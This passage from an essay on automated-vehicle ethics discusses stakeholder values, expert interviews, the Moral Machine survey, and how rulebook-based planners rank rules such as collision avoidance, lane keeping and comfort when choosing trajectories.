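Finally, developers add what they learned to the model, for instance by making comfort depend on whether the road is wet. They repeat the search and the discussion until the model reflects people's expectations well enough.

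The computer found the situation, but people had to point out the splashing because the first model contained no water. The result depends heavily on whom the developers invite, since a fast commuter and a parent with a child on the back of the bicycle may react very differently to the same pass. An animation also conveys distance much better than noise or cold water. Rakow and colleagues offer the example as an illustration and report no trial with cyclists. They also do not specify how to decide when the model is good enough. Complaints after deployment can reveal some of what the discussions missed, but only after cars have bothered cyclists.

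### Three ways to remove the conflict

Developers can change the car's beliefs, its available actions or its goals, and Rakow and colleagues suggest that changing one can be enough. In the cyclist example, some changes work much better than others.

Designers could improve the car's information about its surroundings by adding sensors and software that recognise signs of discomfort. But a cyclist may show such signs only when the car is already alongside, which is too late. Recognising discomfort also achieves nothing unless the car has another option and a reason to choose it. Detecting a wet road in advance would probably be more useful, because the car could then wait or leave more room.

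Changing the available actions is simpler. Developers can disable close overtakes, and testers can easily check that the car never makes one. However, this can delay the car. If the road is too narrow for a wide overtake for 300 metres and the cyclist rides at 20 km/h, the car needs 54 seconds for the stretch instead of the 22 it would need at 50 km/h.

The third option is to relax the goal of saving time and give priority to a wide gap around cyclists. If the car may arrive half a minute later, it can meet both goals, so they no longer conflict in the formal model. The passenger still loses half a minute, but developers have settled this trade-off in advance.

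The second and third changes work best together. If a car were not allowed to overtake closely but still had to arrive on time, these two requirements would conflict again as soon as it got stuck behind a bicycle.

### What experts would have the car do

The car could also save time by overtaking widely where the law forbids it. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put this case to 18 specialists in automated driving in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, psychology, ethics and law.

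The interviews began with open questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre. Suryana and colleagues sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons. They included safety, traffic law, efficiency and comfort, as well as fairness, emissions, courtesy, public acceptance and local custom. One expert said that a car aiming for zero risk might never move. Another said that vehicles have a duty to avoid harming animals as well as people.

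The experts then watched a video in which an automated car, taking a passenger to an important meeting, comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and no safe passing zone is in sight. The interviewers asked what would happen next and why. Some experts also volunteered what the car ought to do.

| Judgement | Main reasons |
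|---|---|
| The car will follow | Its makers programmed it to obey traffic law; overtaking is risky |
| The car should follow | Makers should go on programming cars to obey the law (one expert) |
| The car will overtake, often because the driver takes over | Saving time; discomfort at driving so slowly; the opposite lane is empty |
| The car should overtake | Smoother traffic; less stress for the cyclist and the people in the car; lower emissions; public acceptance |

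The only expert who said the car should stay behind the cyclist was also the only one who specialised in law. Several others thought the car should cross the lines. Some of them argued that a car following close behind also makes a cyclist uncomfortable, which is a drawback of simply disabling close overtakes.

Experts cited safety as a reason both to stay behind the cyclist and to overtake. One considered staying behind safer, while another thought that holding up traffic would create its own risks. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about the situation. A British expert expected the car to overtake because British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist riding below 10 mph. Many of those who predicted an overtake assumed that a human driver would take control, so their predictions don't help in designing a car without a human driver.

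The experts also differed over local customs. A Dutch social scientist wanted vehicles to adapt to regional habits, such as who gives way to whom, and gave the example of cyclists in the Netherlands and the United States, who both want to avoid harm but behave differently at pedestrian crossings. An American safety consultant objected that automated cars should obey the rules at roundabouts even where drivers routinely ignore them. Yet the consultant would let a car depart from the speed limit to match surrounding traffic if keeping to the limit increased the risk, and was among those who wanted the car to overtake the cyclist. The consultant seems to have accepted breaking a rule for safety or smoother traffic, but not merely because everyone else breaks it. Both experts could accept the many customs that break no rule, such as waving another driver through.

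Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. When strictly obeying the law would conflict with values such as comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should act pragmatically, as long as it stays fully safe. The car should still obey the law by default, and any deviation needs tight limits and a justification.

The second guideline is more permissive than it looks, because road authorities often paint solid lines where drivers cannot see far enough to overtake. Suppose the car drives at 40 km/h, the cyclist rides at 20 km/h, and the car must gain 25 metres to pass and pull in again. This takes 4.5 seconds. In that time the car covers 50 metres and an oncoming vehicle at 80 km/h covers 100. The car therefore needs at least 150 metres of visibly empty road, and a lane that is "currently empty" may not stay empty for long enough. Saving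 a passenger half a minute hardly seems worth this risk unless the view is clear.

The study is useful for identifying people's reasons, but it does not reliably show how many people hold them, because Suryana and colleagues found their first participants through their own professional networks and did not ask everyone what the car should do at this point. They also describe one human-factors researcher inconsistently, first as wanting the car to overtake and later as advocating strict rule-following. They asked participants to rank the interests of the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker, which is the most relevant question here, but left the answers for a later publication.

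Experts may also be unaware of what bothers people who spend all day on the road. For this reason, *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) consulted professional and semi-professional drivers as a source of first-hand knowledge about possible harms and benefits.

### What the Moral Machine measured

The largest attempt to ask the public is the Moral Machine survey, which went live as an online game in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, analyse 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players chose which of two groups an automated car should spare. Each session had 13 such dilemmas. The game varied nine factors:

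- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or less fit people
- high or low social status
- passengers or pedestrians
- people crossing legally or illegally
- staying on course or swerving

Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing a younger character was 0.49 higher than that of sparing an older one. If each such dilemma set one age group against the other, players saved the younger group about three times in four. They had weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

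Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preference for humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Players from countries with more economic inequality distinguished more sharply between people of high and low status.

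None of this helps much with the cyclist, because the game did not let players brake earlier, choose a passing distance or weigh a small risk against a delay. Even 40 million answers therefore do not indicate whether a car should leave one metre or two. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that a real car might also be unsure whether someone is a child. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that researchers misuse philosophical thought experiments when they test a vehicle's decision-making against such dilemmas.

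Nyholm (2023) notes in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that philosophers disagree about how far such criticism applies. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) rejects four arguments for ignoring trolley cases, including that they will never happen. In one example, which Keeling takes from earlier writers, an automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus swerves into its lane, too close for braking to prevent a collision.

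A better reply is that dilemmas can isolate principles even if they never occur. A philosopher changes one detail of a case and asks whether the right answer changes too. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, for example, Lawlor (2022) grants that someone should divert the runaway trolley onto the track with one person, but argues that an automated car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path if swerving puts others at risk. Lawlor bases this argument on how moral and legal responsibility is distributed among the people involved.

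If this principle is sound, it also applies on ordinary roads. A car that meets an oncoming van while overtaking a cyclist should not protect its passengers by moving closer to the cyclist. But the principle does not specify how much delay is acceptable to give the cyclist a comfortable gap. Dilemmas can help show which considerations matter, but designers need other evidence, such as how people judge ordinary overtakes, to decide how much weight to give each one. *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars* reaches the related conclusion that the trolley problem offers lessons about method but does not directly settle how self-driving cars should behave.

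### Whose values should count?

On the narrow street, the passenger wants to arrive on time and the cyclist wants room. Residents may want quiet, the manufacturer wants customers, and the legislature has set a rule about overtaking. Even if designers learned exactly what each party values, they would know only that the parties disagree, not how to resolve the disagreement.

Counting preferences is a poor way to decide here because it leaves out how much each person has at stake. Suppose 500 people in cars and 20 cyclists use the street every hour, and close overtakes save each person in a car a few seconds. A vote would favour close overtakes by 500 to 20, although the cyclists bear all of the fear and most of the danger.

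Majorities can also want things that designers should not build. Moral Machine players tended, though only slightly, to spare executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people. Their preference for sparing the young conflicts with the German ethics commission's ban on distinguishing between victims by age. The results also do not represent any country's population, because players chose to take part. Awad and colleagues think that public preferences matter to whether people will buy automated cars and tolerate them on the road, but should not necessarily be the main basis for policy. They hope that governments will organise inclusive consultations.

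Under IEEE 7000, company executives and stakeholder representatives rank the values. Among other criteria, they consider whether the system avoids unnecessary harm, whether it treats people merely as a means to an end, and whether the company can commit to the ranking in its business mission. They must also consider the law, which can raise a value's rank. In the fashion shop, data protection law might put privacy back above helpfulness, regardless of what the customers preferred.

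This protects people whose interests the law already recognises. Cyclists who only want to avoid being splashed and frightened have less protection, and they can influence the ranking only if the company invites someone to speak for them. They also lack the market power of passengers, who can book with another company if they dislike one company's driving, because cyclists cannot choose which cars overtake them.

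Friedman and colleagues' rule of thumb is to prioritise indirect stakeholders whom the system affects strongly, or large groups whom it affects somewhat. These criteria conflict on the narrow street, where a few cyclists are affected strongly and many drivers behind them are affected slightly. UrbanSim, a program they describe that simulates how cities grow, suggests a better approach. Its developers committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy, and left users to weigh other values, such as walkable neighbourhoods or space for businesses.

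Car designers could divide the question in a similar way. Protection from injury would be the same for everyone and not open to a vote. The legislature would set the minimum passing distance, since it answers to cyclists and residents as well as to customers. Above that minimum, designers could consult the people affected about how to trade comfort against delay, giving the most weight to those with the most to lose. They would have to repeat the consultation from time to time. Awad and colleagues point out that their survey recorded opinions before automated cars were in general use, and that those opinions may change once such cars have made life-and-death decisions with identifiable victims.

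## How does a ranked set of rules decide between trajectories?

Once people have agreed that a cyclist's safety outranks a passenger's time, a car's software still has to apply that ranking to the paths it could take. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the path, compares trajectories, which describe where the car would be at each moment over the next few seconds. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced rulebooks in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) and used them to specify how cars should behave at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company that Aptiv owned. A rulebook for a car with ten goals needs only ten rules, a way of scoring each one and an order of priority, while the conflict model of Damm and colleagues may need 1,024 weights.

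### Rules as violation scores

In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives an outcome a violation score. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road, because whether a car keeps enough distance from a cyclist also depends on where the cyclist goes. Rules can represent traffic laws, as well as goals such as comfort or a short journey.

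The way engineers score a breach affects which trajectory the car chooses. If exceeding a limit of 45 km/h always scores 1, a car that has to speed gets the same score however fast it goes. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. Suppose one trajectory stays above the limit for five seconds and peaks at 55 km/h, while another stays above it for two seconds and peaks at 75 km/h. If only time counts, they score 5 and 2, so the car chooses the second. Multiplying by the largest excess changes the scores to 50 and 60, so the car chooses the first. For collisions with people, they propose scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as it can.

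With scores like these, no outcome counts as infeasible. A planner that treats every rule as a hard constraint finds no solution when every trajectory breaks at least one, as with the car travelling at 50 km/h, 15 metres from a dog. A rulebook still ranks the bad options. Censi and colleagues write that the car "must keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option". Physical limits, such as how hard the car can brake, determine which trajectories exist and are not rules the car could break.

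### The condition for "at least as good"

One rule may outrank another, the two may share a rank, or the rulebook may leave them unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of unranked rules. The German ethics commission put people above both. A rulebook based on its advice would keep the suburban car from endangering people to save the dog, but would leave open whether it should hit the dog or the barrier.

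Censi and colleagues define the comparison as follows. Write r(x) for the score of trajectory x on rule r. Then:

> x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x does worse, it does better on a more important one. If y is not also at least as good as x, then x is strictly better. If neither is at least as good as the other, the two are not comparable.

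Rules of the same rank cannot compensate for each other, because the compensating rule has to be strictly higher. If one trajectory does better on one of these rules and worse on another, the two trajectories are not comparable unless a higher rule decides between them. Censi and colleagues prove that preferences are never circular and that two trajectories are equally good only if they have the same score on every rule. When all the rules are ranked in a single sequence, the order is lexicographic, so the planner compares scores on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

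The notation varies between papers. Censi and colleagues draw an arrow from each rule to a more important one. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes arrows from the more important rule to the less important one, although its formula keeps the direction used by Censi and colleagues. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) reverses the inequality sign, so r ≤ r′ means that r is at least as important as r′.

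### Four ways past an obstacle

In Censi and colleagues' main example, a car approaches an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories. For simplicity, three of the rules score only 0 or 1.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: gets stuck behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: passes close by, within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
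| c: crosses the lane boundary and leaves room | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d: does the same by a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Blockage has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them, and the rulebook does not rank one above the other.

Trajectory b is strictly better than a. It is worse only on path length, and it is better on blockage, which is more important. Trajectories c and d also beat a, because their better score on blockage outweighs their worse scores on lane keeping and path length. Trajectories c and d tie on the first three rules, so c wins with its shorter path.

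Trajectory b is worse than c on clearance, and c is worse than b on lane keeping. Blockage is the only rule ranked above either of these, and b and c tie on it, so neither trajectory is at least as good as the other. The shorter path of b does not change this, because path length ranks below both clearance and lane keeping. The same reasoning applies to b and d. No trajectory beats b or c, so the car may take either.

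The winner then depends on how engineers rank the two middle rules:

| Added priority | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Lane keeping above clearance | b, c, d, a |
| Clearance above lane keeping | c, d, b, a |

Censi and colleagues ran both versions on the planner of their Renault Zoe test car, this time scoring clearance by how far the car fell short of the required distance. With lane keeping ranked first, the car planned to stay in its lane and pass a stationary vehicle closely, but with clearance ranked first, it crossed the lane boundary.

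The example assumes that getting past matters more than keeping to the lane. The legal specialist whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed wanted the car to stay behind the cyclist, so would presumably reverse this order. If lane keeping ranked above getting past, the car would wait behind any obstacle it could not pass within its lane.

### Refining a rulebook

Censi and colleagues want a rulebook to start with a few priorities that apply widely and then be made more specific for each country and vehicle through three operations.

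**Priority refinement** ranks two rules that the rulebook had left unranked, as in the obstacle example.

**Rule aggregation** merges rules of the same rank into one, for instance by adding their scores with positive weights. In one test, the car had to change lane shortly before a junction with a stationary vehicle in the way. The planner added together the penalties for changing lane close to the junction and for turning sharply, and the weight on turning determined which path it chose.

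**Rule augmentation** adds a new rule below all the existing ones, where it can only break ties between outcomes that had identical scores.

Censi and colleagues prove that all three operations preserve every strict preference of the original rulebook. The operations may make incomparable trajectories comparable or break a tie, but if b was strictly better than a before, it still is. Adding a rule anywhere else can change these preferences. Suppose a city banned cars from passing stationary vehicles and engineers put the ban above blockage. Trajectory a, previously the worst of the four, would then rank above b, c and d.

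*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) notes that engineers can refine any rulebook into a single sequence, and that the best choice under the sequence is also a best choice under the original. A legislature could therefore fix some priorities and let manufacturers complete the ranking without overruling it. But manufacturers may gain more discretion than anyone intended. In the obstacle example, a manufacturer would decide how close its cars pass to other people's vehicles.

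In 2019, the rulebooks in nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen priority groups. Ranking groups rather than single rules also saves work when priorities change. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, ranks groups so that an ambulance on duty, for example, can put progress above a whole group of road rules.

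### How a planner uses the order

Minimum-violation planning finds the trajectory that breaks the rules least, in order of priority. If the planner has only a few candidate trajectories, it can score each one and compare them directly. Usually, though, the car could steer and brake in infinitely many ways, so the planner has to search.

The planner usually handles one rule at a time. It finds the lowest possible score on the top rule, fixes that score as a constraint, and then minimises the score on the next rule. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) propose using such a planner only when other software has failed to find a trajectory that meets every requirement. Because the resulting manoeuvre breaks a rule deliberately, they want a safety operator or an automated check to approve it. Without approval, the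 car would carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

Xiao and colleagues, at Boston University and the self-driving company Motional, relax the least important rules first. They sort the rules into classes and rank all the classes. In their example, avoiding collisions is the top class, lane keeping and the speed limit share the middle one, and comfort is at the bottom. A trajectory is better if the most important rule it breaks belongs to a lower class. If two trajectories tie on this, the planner compares their highest scores in that class and chooses the trajectory with the lower one. A trajectory that leaves its lane with a score of 0.35 beats one whose highest score in the middle class is 0.40, and both beat a trajectory that causes a collision.

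Their planner first tries to satisfy every rule. If it finds no solution, it tries again with the comfort rule relaxed, then with the middle class relaxed, then with both. It considers relaxing the rule against collisions only if all of these attempts fail. In each attempt, the rules that have not been relaxed are hard constraints. Breaking a relaxed rule incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the breach and is larger for higher classes. The weighted sum of these penalties determines how far the car breaks each relaxed rule.

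This sequence can miss the trajectory that the planner's own ranking defines as best. Suppose a car that brakes comfortably must leave its lane by a metre to avoid an obstacle, while harsh braking would reduce this to 20 centimetres. The planner relaxes the middle class of rules while still enforcing comfort, finds the one-metre solution and stops searching. It never tries harsh braking, even though lane keeping outranks comfort.

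Comparing only the highest score in a class causes another problem. Two trajectories with a lane-keeping score of 0.35 tie even if one has no speeding and the other has a speeding score of 0.30. The one without speeding is plainly better, and the original rulebook would rank it higher. For the same reason, Censi and colleagues allow engineers to merge rules only with a formula in which raising either score always makes the total worse. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a later version of the work, keeps the comparison by highest score.

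The number of attempts doubles with each added class, from 8 for three classes to 4,096 for the dozen groups that Censi and colleagues expected. Each attempt requires solving a small optimisation problem at each time step, which usually took Xiao and colleagues less than a hundredth of a second. At that speed, 4,096 attempts would take up to 34 minutes for a five-second trajectory divided into steps of a tenth of a second. Running them in parallel would help, but a car on the road needs a much faster method.

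### Strict order against weighted sum

The common alternative to ranking is to multiply each score by a weight, add the results and choose the trajectory with the lowest total. The planner then solves one problem instead of many. Four invented options show how the two methods fail in opposite ways. The first two use scores from Halder and colleagues. The higher-priority rule has a weight of 1,000 and the lower-priority rule has a weight of 1.

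| Option | Score on higher rule | Score on lower rule | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.005 | 100 | 3,105 |
| 2 | 3.006 | 2 | 3,008 |
| 3 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

Suppose the higher rule measures how many metres a car strays from its lane and the lower rule measures how many seconds it delays others. A strict order ranks option 1 above option 2, so the car delays others for an extra 98 seconds to stay one millimetre closer to its lane. The weighted sum ranks option 2 higher, which is the sensible result.

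Suppose a score of 1 on the higher rule means a collision. The strict order chooses option 3, a 20-minute delay, while the weighted sum chooses option 4, the collision. Raising the weight to 10,000 prevents this, but the weighted sum would still choose a collision over a delay of just under three hours.

A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead cannot accumulate hours of delay in one plan, so large weights work better in practice than this example suggests. They still don't reproduce a strict order, because however large the weight, a small enough breach of the higher rule is penalized less than some breach of the lower one. Penlington and colleagues cite a 1954 proof that no formula can turn a strict order over two continuous scores into a single number.

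Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, accept this limitation in exchange for speed. Their planner at TORC Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The weights of neighbouring tiers differ by orders of magnitude. They call this a bias towards the higher tiers, because a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a breach in a higher one.

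Their planner also squares each breach, so small ones add almost no penalty. With invented weights of 10,000 for safety and 10 for comfort, a comfort breach of 1 adds a penalty of 10, but a safety breach of 0.03 adds only 9. The planner would therefore accept the safety breach to avoid the discomfort.

The planner computes a new plan ten times a second, taking a median of 28 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. Hajieghrary and colleagues tested it in simulation on 150 recorded traffic scenarios from Waymo and compared it with a replay of the original human driving. Its average compliance across 16 safety and regulatory rules was only 0.04 percentage points lower than in the replay, but compliance was 2.3 points lower for the speed limit and 2.9 points lower for staying off surfaces where a car should not drive. In every cycle, the software records how far each rule was from being satisfied,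 so engineers can at least see which rules the planner sacrificed.

Penlington and colleagues combine the two methods. Handling one rule at a time can trap a planner, because it settles the higher rules without considering how this affects the lower ones. Their planner starts with a weighted sum of all the rules and gradually shrinks the weights of the less important ones, so that the result approaches a strict order. They tested it in 15 versions of a scene in which a vehicle cuts in and brakes for a traffic jam. Arriving on time ranked above lane keeping, so the car should have moved into the free lane. The rule-by-rule planner stayed in the queue in all 15 versions, while the new one changed lanes in 14 and had the better result in 13.

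The new planner nevertheless did worse on average on the most important rule, which covers collisions and clearance. Its mean score of 0.0038 was small but about 68 times the rule-by-rule planner's. In one version, the vehicle that cut in pushed the car onto the shoulder. The new planner won most of the comparisons, but that is weak evidence of safety when a few bad outcomes matter most.

### When a trivial breach decides

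A strict order can sacrifice a great deal on a lower-ranked rule for a tiny improvement on a higher-ranked one. Suppose clearance ranks above lane keeping and the car must leave 1.5 metres when it passes a parked van. If it can leave 1.49 metres without crossing the lane boundary, a strict order makes it cross the boundary to gain one centimetre. Xiao and colleagues met a similar problem when they used their method to judge given trajectories. A trajectory failed if the software could find even a slightly better one, so they suggested adding a "provisional pass".

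Scoring each rule only as kept or broken ignores how badly it is broken. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks trajectories by which rules they satisfy. A trajectory that exceeds the speed limit by 1 km/h therefore ranks the same as one that exceeds it by 40 km/h, if they otherwise satisfy the same rules.

Halder and colleagues instead divide each rule's scores into a few levels. They suggest that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h is practically the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse. In their example, a car has to pass a broken-down vehicle, and the priorities are, in order, avoiding collisions, making progress and keeping to the lane.

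| Trajectory | Collision (0–1) | Lack of progress (0–6) | Leaving the lane (0–3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The total is 32 times the collision level, plus 4 times the progress level, plus the lane level. The two lower rules together add at most 27, so they cannot outweigh a collision, and the lane level cannot outweigh a difference in progress. A weighted sum can therefore reproduce a strict order exactly when the number of levels is limited.

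Rounding the scores into levels also changes which car wins. The car that gets furthest would come first under a strict order of the unrounded scores, even though it never returns to its lane. Its lead in progress is small, so after rounding it shares a progress level with the car that does return to its lane, and that car wins on lane keeping.

The difficulty remains at the boundaries between levels. If a new level starts at 5 km/h over the limit, 4.9 and 5.1 count as different while 5.1 and 9.9 may count as the same. Halder and colleagues found in 10,000 simulated problems that using more levels brought the result closer to that of the strict order. This is useful if the strict order is the ideal, but it also brings back the sensitivity to small differences that the levels were meant to remove. Developers need to choose boundaries that reflect differences people care about rather than add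 as many levels as possible.

Wongpiromsarn proposes thresholds, which also take uncertainty into account. Each rule receives a measure of risk, such as the average or the worst possible score, and a limit up to which the risk is acceptable. The rule's new score is the amount by which the risk exceeds the limit, or zero if it does not. In the example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) is 25 metres from a group of pedestrians on the pavement. It has four options:

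| Trajectory | Chance of hitting someone | Metres out of lane | Slowing of traffic (m/s) | Discomfort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slows gently | 1% | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brakes hard to a stop | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Keeps its speed but moves aside | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both, with neither placed above the other. Without thresholds, the car would brake hard, making an emergency stop whenever it passed such a group of pedestrians. If designers accept a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, the car keeps the same speed, because doing so breaks no other rule. If they accept only a smaller chance but let the car leave its lane by a metre, it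 moves aside.

The threshold determines who bears the risk. A fleet that accepted a 0.1 per cent risk of hitting a pedestrian in each encounter would hit one about once in every thousand encounters, which few people would tolerate. The figures are illustrative, but they show that a limit that sounds strict for one manoeuvre can be far too lax for a fleet. A threshold also removes any reason to reduce the risk further once it is acceptable, so the car may take nine-tenths of the permitted risk for a slightly smoother ride when it could have taken one-tenth.

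A fixed limit prevents circular rankings, which can occur under the simpler remedy of ignoring small differences between any two trajectories. Suppose the planner treats differences of less than 1 on the higher rule as ties, and three trajectories have these scores on the higher and lower rules: X has 0 and 3, Y has 0.8 and 2, and Z has 1.6 and 1. Y beats X and Z beats Y on the lower rule, but X beats Z on the higher rule because their difference there is too large to ignore. Each trajectory loses to another, so the planner has no best choice. With a fixed limit, each trajectory has one adjusted score per rule, and Wongpiromsarn proves that such circles cannot occur.

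Thresholds can also simplify the search. In the September 2026 paper, Wongpiromsarn describes a planner that works through the rules in order. For each rule, it keeps the remaining options that meet the rule's limit, and minimises that rule's risk only if none do. It can stop at any time and report how far its choice might be from the best one. This guarantee holds only if engineers know how quickly each risk can change when the car's behaviour changes slightly, which may be hard to establish in traffic.

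### Accepting a collision to avoid blame

A more serious difficulty is choosing which rules to rank highest. Censi and colleagues describe a car that can no longer avoid a crash. It can hit an obstacle in its own lane, or swerve and hit an oncoming vehicle, which would make the crash its fault. They split the rule against collisions in two and rank avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding collisions that someone else causes, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

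They tested this ordering with a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second (34 km/h). Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and approach at 1 metre per second. The one in the car's lane is driving the wrong way. The car may brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it cannot stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike and scored them by impact speed, the car swerved, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranked at-fault collisions higher, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle.

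The difference in harm here would probably be small. By a simple calculation, the car would hit the vehicle in its own lane at about 4.1 metres per second. If swerving gave it one more metre, it would hit the other vehicle at about 3.4 metres per second, with roughly a third less kinetic energy. But the ranking sets no limit on this difference, so the car would also hit a wrong-way driver at 50 km/h to avoid scraping an innocent one at 5 km/h.

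Wongpiromsarn mentions a crash in Romania in which a Tesla swerved out of its lane to avoid someone who had fallen in the road, then hit an oncoming car. If hitting the fallen person would not have been the Tesla's fault, a rulebook that ranks avoiding fault first would have ruled out the swerve, even if the car could not have stopped in time.

One can reasonably argue that fault should carry some weight, because the people in the oncoming car did not help create the danger, and a vehicle that swerves into them transfers it to them. The duty of care that D'Amato and colleagues describe supports this view, as does predictability, since drivers rely on oncoming traffic to stay on its own side of the road. But a ranking that puts fault above injury also protects the manufacturer from claims, and it requires software to judge fault in a fraction of a second, when a court might take months.

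A designer could rank injury to people above both kinds of collision, and Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of the hierarchy they sketch for a robotaxi. But if the planner measures injury on a continuous scale, two crashes will almost never tie, so fault will hardly ever affect the choice. The car would swerve into an innocent driver for a reduction in harm too small for anyone to notice.

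A better compromise is to use graded scores, which divide expected injury into a few levels, from none to fatal, and to consider fault only when trajectories fall into the same level. Impacts at 3.4 and 4.1 metres per second would probably share a level, so the car in the test would stay in its lane. Hitting a person on the road at speed would probably fall into a higher level than a crash between two cars whose occupants have seat belts and airbags, so the car in the Romanian case could still swerve.

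D'Amato and colleagues would presumably reject that swerve, and no scoring method can settle the disagreement. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation, rather than engineers, should set priorities about safety and liability after an informed public debate. German law already requires putting human life first, which is hard to reconcile with a rulebook that ranks blame above injury.

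## What are the alternatives to a fixed priority order?

Suppose an automated car is in the left of two same-direction lanes separated by a solid line. An ambulance approaches from behind with its siren on, and the car can make way only by crossing the line into the right lane. A rulebook can resolve this conflict by ranking three rules from highest to lowest priority: avoid collisions, make way for emergency vehicles, and do not cross solid lines. Under this ranking, the car crosses the line if the right lane is clear.

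The fixed order's answer is easy to check, but it requires someone to have foreseen the case. It also assumes that the software knows an ambulance is behind the car, and it ignores how much time the patient would gain. Researchers have proposed several other methods that each address some of these weaknesses. They have developed these methods only on paper or in simulation, whereas Censi and colleagues ran rulebooks on a test car's planner.

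### Arguing from values

Obeying a rule can occasionally defeat its purpose. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, give the example of bollards that keep vehicles out of a park to protect the people in it. If someone in the park has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance. Software that deletes every forbidden manoeuvre from a car's options has the same flaw. Bench-Capon and Modgil propose that machines instead reason about the values behind the rules, using a method called value-based argumentation.

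The software starts from a diagram of possible situations and the actions that lead from one to the next. Each step combines the actions of everyone involved, such as "this car changes lane and the oncoming car stops", and is labelled with the values it promotes or demotes. Each promoted value gives an argument for the action, and each demoted value gives an argument against it. Other arguments can challenge assumptions, for instance that the oncoming car will stop. An argument defeats another that it attacks unless the other rests on a more important value. The outcome therefore depends on the ranking of the values, which is called an audience.

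In one traffic example, a British driver, who should normally keep left, meets a stationary obstacle while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Both drivers still have time to stop safely. Each can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, so there are 25 possible pairs of actions. The values at stake are each driver's progress and safety, and the safety of pedestrians.

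If the driver continues or merely slows down, the car hits the obstacle. Stopping is safe but sacrifices progress. Changing lane costs only the other driver's progress if the oncoming car stops, but causes a head-on collision if it does not. Mounting the pavement endangers an unknown number of pedestrians. A driver who ranks safety above progress therefore stops. If nothing is coming, however, changing lane allows progress at no risk, so it is better than either waiting or mounting the pavement. The reasoning produces both the decision to break the rule and the best way to break it. (Bench-Capon and Modgil count any departure from the main rule as a violation, even if the law has an exception for it.)

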